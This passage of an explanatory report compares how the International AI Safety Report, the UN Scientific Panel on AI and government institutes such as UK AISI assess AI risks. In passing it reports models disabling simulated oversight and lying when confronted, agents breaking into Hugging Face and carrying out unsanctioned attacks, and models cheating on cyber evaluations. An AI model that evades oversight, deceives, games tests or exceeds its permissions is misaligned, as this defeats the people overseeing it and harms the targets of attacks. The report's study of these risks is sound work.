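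The note also covers AI "co-scientists", which help with research and have rediscovered findings that scientists had not yet published. Specialised biological tools are a further concern. Researchers used one to design a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects only bacteria, but this was the first time anyone had designed a whole genome with generative AI. Another study rated 23 per cent of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source.

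Better tools do not directly translate into more attacks. A novice would still have to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how far these barriers still hold. The writers list other gaps:

- Developers report their test results in varying detail and withhold some as too sensitive.
- Evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several.
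- It is unclear whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or enables beginners.

The last gap matters a great deal for policy because AI that mainly helps beginners would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while AI that mainly helps experts would keep that number small but make each expert more dangerous.

Critics can also point out that much of this evidence comes from AI companies. The newer uplift study is in Anthropic's own documentation for its Claude models. Company documents are marked with an asterisk in the chapter's references, but the asterisk doesn't indicate the quality of the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has helped fund another uplift study but had not reported results when the writers finished. Leaving out company research would have removed the only real-world study in the chapter that found substantial uplift.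 The better remedy would be for outsiders to repeat the study with more participants, but they would need access to models without their safeguards.

### Putting a disagreement on paper

Loss of control is the risk experts disagree about most. It means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would detect dangerous behaviour in time.

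The International AI Safety Report traces the dispute over loss of control to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable enough to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. It sets out the evidence on each question rather than averaging the competing views or choosing between them. In one laboratory study, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements when confronted. But AI agents in 2025 still failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent the computing power they would need to copy themselves. The report concludes from this evidence that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas.

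The International AI Safety Report's account of expert disagreement is more useful than a list of opposing quotations because it shows what might change someone's mind. A sceptic who relies on agents' failure at long tasks should reconsider if agents begin to work unaided for weeks. Someone worried about deception should worry less if researchers find a reliable way to detect it. The report also acknowledges that nobody can yet say how capable a model would have to be before the risk justified mandatory measures.

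The report's phrase "some experts" could mean five people or half the field. The 2024 rules require the writers to say where experts agree and why they disagree, but not how many are on each side. Open letters don't show this either, so finding out would take a survey with a known sample.

### What "likely" means

The International AI Safety Report gives numbers for measured results, such as test scores, but mostly uses words for uncertain judgements. According to the report, general-purpose AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, and better biosecurity can "probably" reduce some biological risks. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90 per cent. The chapters on biological risks and loss of control give no probability of disaster.

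The IPCC has tried to solve this problem with calibrated language, which means that its authors use fixed terms with published definitions. When they can estimate a probability, they choose from this scale:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
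| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

This lets readers check the authors' judgement. If they call 100 statements likely and events later settle them all, at least about 66 should turn out to be true. If only 40 do, the authors were overconfident.

The IPCC has a second scale for how well supported a finding is. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC can use this scale even when it has no basis for a probability.

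The finding on biological uplift could take any of these forms. The ratings in the second and third are made up to show how the forms differ.

- **In the Safety Report's style:** Studies suggest that AI gives novices substantially more help than the internet alone, but larger studies need to confirm this.
- **With an IPCC confidence rating:** AI gives novices substantially more help than the internet alone (limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence).
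- **With an IPCC likelihood rating:** AI likely gives novices substantially more help than the internet alone, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

The first version describes what kind of research would help. The second is easier to compare with other findings and with the next edition, where a rise from low to medium confidence would be obvious. The third makes the strongest claim, which the IPCC would probably not make with so few studies.

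The Safety Report has good reasons to describe risks such as loss of control in words rather than probabilities. Climate scientists have long records and well-tested physical models, and AI assessors have neither. A single figure could also hide disagreement, since the average of 1 per cent and 50 per cent might match nobody's opinion. But these reasons do not apply to the confidence scale, which requires no probabilities. The report could have used that scale and still omitted the probabilities that are hardest to estimate.

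The 2026 edition goes further in quantifying capabilities. It adds forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Its summary, however, calls it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, which no outcome could prove wrong. Governments could use a probability for each possibility to decide how much to prepare for it.

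### Keeping up between editions

An annual report on AI can go out of date before the next one is published. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents can complete tasks about 3.3 times as long after a year.

Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates in late 2025. Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, says a single yearly publication is too slow because important changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks. The first update covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published that November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled during 2025, but it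 was unclear how well the frameworks worked in practice, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

The updates are quicker to produce because they cover less, and the writers did not have to revise every chapter. The Panel again gave only technical feedback. But a risk that appears in neither update may have changed just as much as the risks they cover, so a government can't use the updates to compare all the risks as of a single date.

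It is also unclear how regularly key updates will appear. The page for the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, still listed only two since January 2025. The following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and governments might want an update within weeks of an event like that. The 2024 rules set no timetable for updates and included only a request that the secretariat explore options for reports after 2024.

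### Depending on Britain

The Safety Report has international writers and advisers, but the British government commissioned it and owns the copyright. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. The UK institute also tests AI models, so some of the people organising the report work for a body whose research may appear in it.

The secretariat has no vote on the findings but has some influence over the report. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the chair on whom to recruit, collects the Panel's comments, coordinates the edits and suggests how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The main check on this influence is that the chair has the final say and the independent writers have full discretion over the content. The arrangement has outlasted the Conservative government that set it up, which suggests that it does not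 depend on one party, though it still needs one country to keep providing the staff.

Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page. They had not moved it by the second edition. The United Nations may seem an obvious candidate, particularly since Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Moving the secretariat there would make the Safety Report less dependent on Britain but could also give more governments a say in who writes it.

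## How the UN scientific panel is appointed, run and kept independent

The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since February 2026. The UN Panel's 40 members assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Like the Safety Report, the panel synthesises existing research and may not prescribe policy. But it covers more subjects, and its members are appointed by the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a seat.

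### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a scientific basis, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. In September 2024 the body recommended a regular policy dialogue and a scientific panel like those for climate change and atomic radiation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

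Governments agreed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Diplomats negotiated the details from January to August 2025. They added an explicit limit to non-military AI only in the third revision of the draft, published on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It sets the panel's size, tasks and method of appointment, but contains no rules on how members should write a report or settle disagreements.

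The agreement did not last. At a Security Council debate that September, the United States opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members.

### Choosing 40 members

Guterres held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. Under the resolution, he had to choose members based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Governments could nominate candidates, but Guterres only had to give their nominations "due consideration".

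The Secretary-General sent the General Assembly a list of 19 women and 21 men. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so they could not reject individual candidates. Ukraine abstained. Its representative said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

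The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. She said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and wanted the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition.

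The objection misdescribes the panel's powers, since its reports must be non-prescriptive and the Dialogue can't regulate or enforce anything. It has more force against what might follow, because governments that share an account of the risks may find it easier to negotiate rules. A government that does not want international rules therefore has reason to object early. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the panel, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

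The terms of all 40 panel members end on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly did not stagger them or say whether members may serve again, so the whole membership could change at once. A new group might judge the same evidence differently, which would make it hard for readers to tell whether the risk itself had changed.

### The working year

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Members can also elect up to three vice-chairs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

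The panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs whenever its members think it necessary. It released the first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, in September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

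The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. More than 3,000 people attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills, particularly in developing countries. They did not agree on what international AI governance should cover or which institutions should carry it out.

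The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI before a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

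At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. The members will present their next annual report in May, about four months before governments can start deciding the panel's future. Governments can't edit the report, but the members know that the panel could lose support if governments dislike it.

### The Preliminary Report

The first report had to be ready for Geneva, which left the members about three months. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The press release for the launch on 1 July, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), promises a first comprehensive report in 2027. The Preliminary Report covers seven domains:

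- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This range lets members discuss harms that fall outside the eight risks in the 2026 Safety Report. For example, the full report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites research on machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The translations turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. A hospital using such a system can do serious harm even if the underlying model is far less capable than the most advanced ones.

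The members also cover benefits, and their work is strongest where studies conflict. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, which is more useful to a labour minister than an average of the two results would be.

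The members counted over 40 types of governance instruments, including laws, voluntary commitments, codes of ethics and technical standards. They found that these instruments were fragmented and concentrated within companies, and that their real-world effects were rarely measured. Some provide no way to measure anything, and others track only inputs. For example, a company could count how many employees had taken an ethics course without checking whether its hiring software had become fairer.

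In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden object to this emphasis. They argue that members should have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that governments that believe existing rules are useless will turn to arbitrary measures. Their example is a US export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. That order came before the report, so the panel can't have prompted it. But the objection rests on a sound distinction between a lack of evidence that a law works and evidence that it fails. Governments should respond to the finding by measuring how well their rules work before they discard them.

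The panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions: the effectiveness of governance, economy-wide productivity, jobs, the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, environmental harm, the global supply chain, and long-term effects on individuals and societies. Research funders can use this list to see where new studies would help most. The panel also warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so policies based on it may not suit the places where most of the world's workers live.

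The members describe the text as "a broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell a sentence that all 40 support from one that a quarter of them reject. Tucker and colleagues criticise this because the panel is meant to document scientific disagreements as well as agreement. The members report disagreements between published studies, such as those on Danish and American workers, but not disagreements among themselves.

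### What it lacks as a risk assessment

The Preliminary Report identifies many harms but analyses their likelihood and severity unevenly. The panel's mandate leaves it mostly to governments to judge what is acceptable.

The panel does not rank the risks. Its members say they concentrate on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but don't explain how they chose them. Tucker and colleagues think frontier AI and catastrophic risks get too much attention and suspect that this reflects the research interests of prominent members. That suspicion is hard to assess because most of the seven domains deal largely with the effects of systems already in use. The complaint about method is stronger, because without selection criteria a reader can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it is dangerous or because an expert on it happened to be on the panel.

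The members also give no probabilities for the gravest risks. They write that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is true at almost any probability above zero. They do use numerical forecasts in the chapter on economics. In one survey they cite, the median estimate among economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters was that AI will add about 1.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth by 2030. Since the members evidently don't object to expert estimates in principle, they could have cited them for some of the security risks too, or at least rated their confidence in each finding as the IPCC does.

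Third, the members do not describe a method that another team, or the same team a year later, could repeat. They do not state how they searched for studies, which ones they excluded or how much weight they gave to a company's own results. Some of their figures could still serve as a baseline, because researchers can count them again next year. For example, the members report that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

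Test scores make a poorer baseline. The panel cites a top score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. That November, Anthropic reported that a new model scored 74.2 per cent with tools. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer measure improvement.

Speakers at the launch went further than the report. Ressa said the risks to societies, security and the human species were "too high". Readers could easily mistake this judgement about what is acceptable for a finding of the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the findings on inequality as "independently verified", although the panel's job is to synthesise studies, not replicate them.

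### No military AI

The General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, so members do not assess autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. They concluded that the limit also applies to chemical and biological risks "to the extent that they concern military domain". They can therefore examine whether AI would help a terrorist group, but not an army, make a pathogen.

Much of the evidence about how terrorist groups might use AI also applies to governments. For example, a study of how well a model solves laboratory problems is relevant to anyone who might use the model. Equipment and materials are serious obstacles for a small group, but a state programme may need less help with them. If AI removed a scientific obstacle, a state might therefore be able to benefit first. The panel can cite the study, but it can't report that conclusion about states.

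Members also discuss cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at length without explaining how they separate civilian from military risks, though armies and criminals can exploit the same software flaw. Governments that want a full assessment of AI and security will need other sources on the military risks.

### Who can change the text

Nobody outside the panel has to approve its findings, which the UN says are "not subject to UN review or approval". Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summary for policymakers, but the resolution gives governments no opportunity to do so.

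This freedom probably affected the content. The Preliminary Report cites a study covering 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. Diplomats from those countries might well have tried to remove this finding if they had been able to.

Members were still tactful. They describe automated calls that imitated "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting, but don't name the president or the country. They identify Romania only in a footnote as the country where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election after digital interference. They may have had good reasons, but experts who write for 193 governments can soften a text without being asked.

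How members reach their decisions is less clear. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. Governments set the rules of procedure for the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, IPBES, but the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out its rules themselves and then apply them.

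After the February vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The Preliminary Report was published less than five months later. It gave the number of meetings but not the share of members needed for a "broad consensus" or what happens to a minority view. The short deadline partly explains these omissions. But until members publish such rules, nobody can check whether they followed them.

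Governments also wanted the panel to be independent of the UN's own officials. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes interpret rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and asked for support from across the UN system. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies.

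Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit the text. They report to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. This split protects the content to some extent, but Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the digital office has its own policy aims.

### Company posts and donors

Nearly all governments agreed that the technology industry should not influence the panel. According to Oweke, however, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies two members with company posts: Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft. The limit of two members per affiliation keeps any one company from dominating, but it does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole.

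The case for including company researchers is that they know how developers build and test models, and that four members can't outvote the other 36. But they may be the only members who know whether a claim about a company's unpublished work is true, which would give them more influence than their four votes alone.

Members' ties to organisations other than large companies can also create conflicts of interest. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Such organisations have donors and may benefit if governments take the risks of AI more seriously. Members must disclose these interests to the UN when they apply and while they serve. But the Preliminary Report contains no individual declarations, so outsiders have to rely on the UN to spot any conflict.

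Other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interests in different ways. Tucker and colleagues write that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing declarations as the European Medicines Agency does and adding rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

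The General Assembly told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources". When a reporter pointed out at a press conference that there were none, Guterres said he was confident he would find funding, according to the UN transcript. The Preliminary Report lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. The panel warns about the concentration of AI in wealthy countries and technology firms, yet all three donor countries are wealthy and the fund was built on technology money. These donors may simply have been the ones willing to pay.

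A more serious charge came in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The panel's public disclosures can't settle the matter because they identify who supports the panel but not who funds the members' own institutions or research, where such ties could also lie. The UN answers questions about impartiality by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. If it has acknowledged conflicts, that answer is no longer enough, because disclosing a conflict does not necessarily resolve it.

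A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding. The Preliminary Report is critical of the leading developers. The members write that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and they want independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft. However, a donor could also influence which risks get the most attention. That would be harder to detect in a finished text, which makes the lack of published selection criteria more damaging.

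### The case for a larger government role

During the negotiations, developing countries asked for a larger part in nominating experts and for a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. Oweke, who argued the developing countries' side, thinks a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, because governments are more likely to use findings from a body that responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, and may ignore one that is cut off from them.

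Just before the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, Uruguay's representative, speaking for these countries and China, called for them to be fairly included in shaping AI governance. After the vote, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran said developing countries must be heard.

Formal ways to influence the panel matter most to countries without informal ones. Many of the leading AI companies and researchers are in the United States, so American work reaches the panel whatever the US government thinks of the panel. A small country with no frontier developer and few AI researchers lacks that informal influence. If it can't help choose the panel's questions, members may never study the ones it most needs answered.

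The danger is that every government would get the same channel, including those that don't want the panel to report on surveillance or media control. Involving different groups at different stages, as Cash and colleagues describe, could reduce this danger. For example, governments could submit questions at the start of each year, while panel members kept sole control over the evidence and the text. The panel has already said it will take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and accept new tasks from member states. This gives developing countries part of what they wanted, but only if panel members explain which requests they accept and why.

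### A definition without developers

The panel's members define AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that this apparently neutral definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He sees it as the latest step in a gradual shift in official definitions since 2019, and fears that governments will repeat the omission in their policies.

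Salvaggio points out that the members contradict their own definition. In the chapter on human rights, they identify decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm. Another passage also supports his argument. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or excessive flattery, to prolong conversations. But it was companies that trained them on human preferences and chose which behaviour to reward. A regulator who wants less flattery needs to know who made those choices.

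The charge goes too far if it is meant to cover the whole report. Elsewhere in the report, members write that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A definition of AI also does not have to settle who is responsible for it. The AI Act defines an AI system in similar terms, then separately defines the "provider" and gives providers legal duties. The risk is greater in documents that borrow only the definition, since their readers will not see the chapters that assign responsibility.

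### Four ways to monitor a risk

The table sets out the four UN models of risk monitoring that Fournier-Tombs describes.

| Example | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Researchers around the world | An international panel | The whole world |
| Famine | The UN | The UN | Vulnerable countries, one by one |
| Epidemics and nuclear safety | Each state | Each state, which reports to the UN | One country at a time |
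| Fields in which the UN only gathers data | The UN | National bodies | One country at a time |

The UN Panel now follows the model used for assessing climate change. Researchers and companies produce the evidence, and an international group of experts analyses it for the whole world. Members have no inspectors and can't require a government or a company to hand over data.

This works reasonably well for questions about what a model can do, since a model that can find software flaws in Canada can also find them in Kenya. It works less well for harms that depend on local conditions. For example, a global average would hide the difference between American and Danish workers, and a Tigrinya-speaking patient faces a danger that an English-speaking patient does not.

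If the panel adds national assessments later, as Fournier-Tombs expects, it will need a second model. The model used for epidemics would be hard to copy now because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI systems. Under the famine model, UN analysts would avoid this problem by going to the countries most at risk, but the UN would need permanent staff and a steadier income than voluntary donations. It would also need a threshold for AI equivalent to the level of food insecurity at which aid can begin, and nobody has set one.

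One map in the Preliminary Report shows what a national measure could look like. It scores countries from 0.02 to 0.89 on how many AI datasets and models are available in their people's native languages. Researchers could update the scores every year so that governments could see whether their own had improved.

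## How government institutes test AI models

The UN Panel and the Safety Report mostly assess evidence that others have produced. Some of it comes from government institutes that test AI models themselves. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). These institutes rely mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do as evidence of the harm it could cause.

### From a task to a judgement about risk

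A capability evaluation starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a company's network. The evaluators work out which abilities an attacker would need and build a task that requires them. They run the model on the task several times, compare its results with what people can do, and infer how much the model would increase the danger.

To test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, AISI builds simulated computer networks called ranges. An AI agent is given a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without human help. In May 2026 AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in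 new AISI tests*.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent for the first range and from about 11 to 60 per cent for the second. The exact rate may matter less than the model's ability to succeed at all, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a company that notices the first one will probably strengthen its defences.

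The table follows the example through each step and shows where the reasoning could fail.

| Step | In the cyber example | How the inference could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | An attack that shuts down a company's network | Another harm may matter more, and nobody tested for it |
| Name the ability | Breaking into a network in many linked steps, unaided | Attackers may also need money or accomplices, or may do the hardest steps themselves |
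| Build a task | A simulated network | Real networks may have staff watching for intruders, or weaker defences than the simulation |
| Run the model | Ten attempts on each range | The testers may allow too little computing power, or the model may cheat |
| Compare with people | How often a skilled professional succeeds, and how quickly | The people tested may not resemble real attackers |
| Infer the risk | The model would help criminals break into networks | Criminals may not get access to it, and defenders can use it too |

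The meaning of a score can depend heavily on how much skill and time a person would need for the same task. A model that completes a cyber range overnight could give a small gang abilities it could never afford to hire, if the same work would take a professional a week. The score would mean little if a computing student could finish the range in an afternoon.

The final inference, from a success rate of six out of ten in a simulation to the probability of an attack, is the weakest. That probability also depends on how many people want to attack and whether they can get the model, so estimating it takes other methods.

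### Who tests, and on what terms

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Companies may give it much more access than customers get, including to versions without the usual filters against misuse and to the full text of a model's reasoning. AISI publishes many of its results.

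A company can also decline to take part. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Only US vetting organisations had received the model. AISI researchers included Mythos 5.1 in experiments they published in October, but by then the model was already in use.

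Even when a company cooperates, the public may learn the results late. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September. On 28 September, AISI published its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's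 findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells US security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. If a model exceeds the test's secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives the government no power to license models or clear them for release, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out, so a developer can decline.

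The White House finalised its scheme for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments. This would take extra time, but several such centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

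The American government has used trade law, rather than its testing scheme, to interrupt the availability of AI models in the United States over safety concerns. In the summer, export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models after the Commerce Department became concerned that users could bypass their safeguards.

Other countries have their own institutes. In November 2024 the European Union and nine countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya, founded what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. They also run joint exercises, including one in 2025 that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises are mainly meant to improve testing methods. If two institutes test the same agent and get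 different scores, they can look for the cause before a government relies on either score.

Institutes also work in pairs. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024. In 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

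At the end of 2026, the terms were as follows.

| Tester | Basis for access | Publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Many results | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements | Stopped by August 2026 | None |
| US scheme under Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Classified | None, unless the developer agrees to wait |
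| International network | None of its own; members use theirs | Shared methods and some joint results | None |

The European Union is unusual among the network's members because its AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. A small country that joins gains methods and contacts but still has to persuade a company to let it test an unreleased model.

### Effort, cheating and worn-out tests

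AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the whole field seems to advance. A government comparing this year's score with last year's could therefore mistake the effect of a higher limit for an improvement in the model. It could also underestimate the threat from a rich attacker who uses more computing power than the testers did.

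Models also cheat, passing tests by shortcuts that don't show the ability the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can catch some of it by reading the record of what the model did, but this takes far longer than counting passes.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete is doubling every few months, so evaluators keep needing harder tasks. Replacing a test makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones, unless testers run the same models on both tests.

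The results are still useful for planning. AISI found in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, when testers find that a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, defenders have perhaps half a year before criminals can run a similarly capable model without the developer's safeguards.

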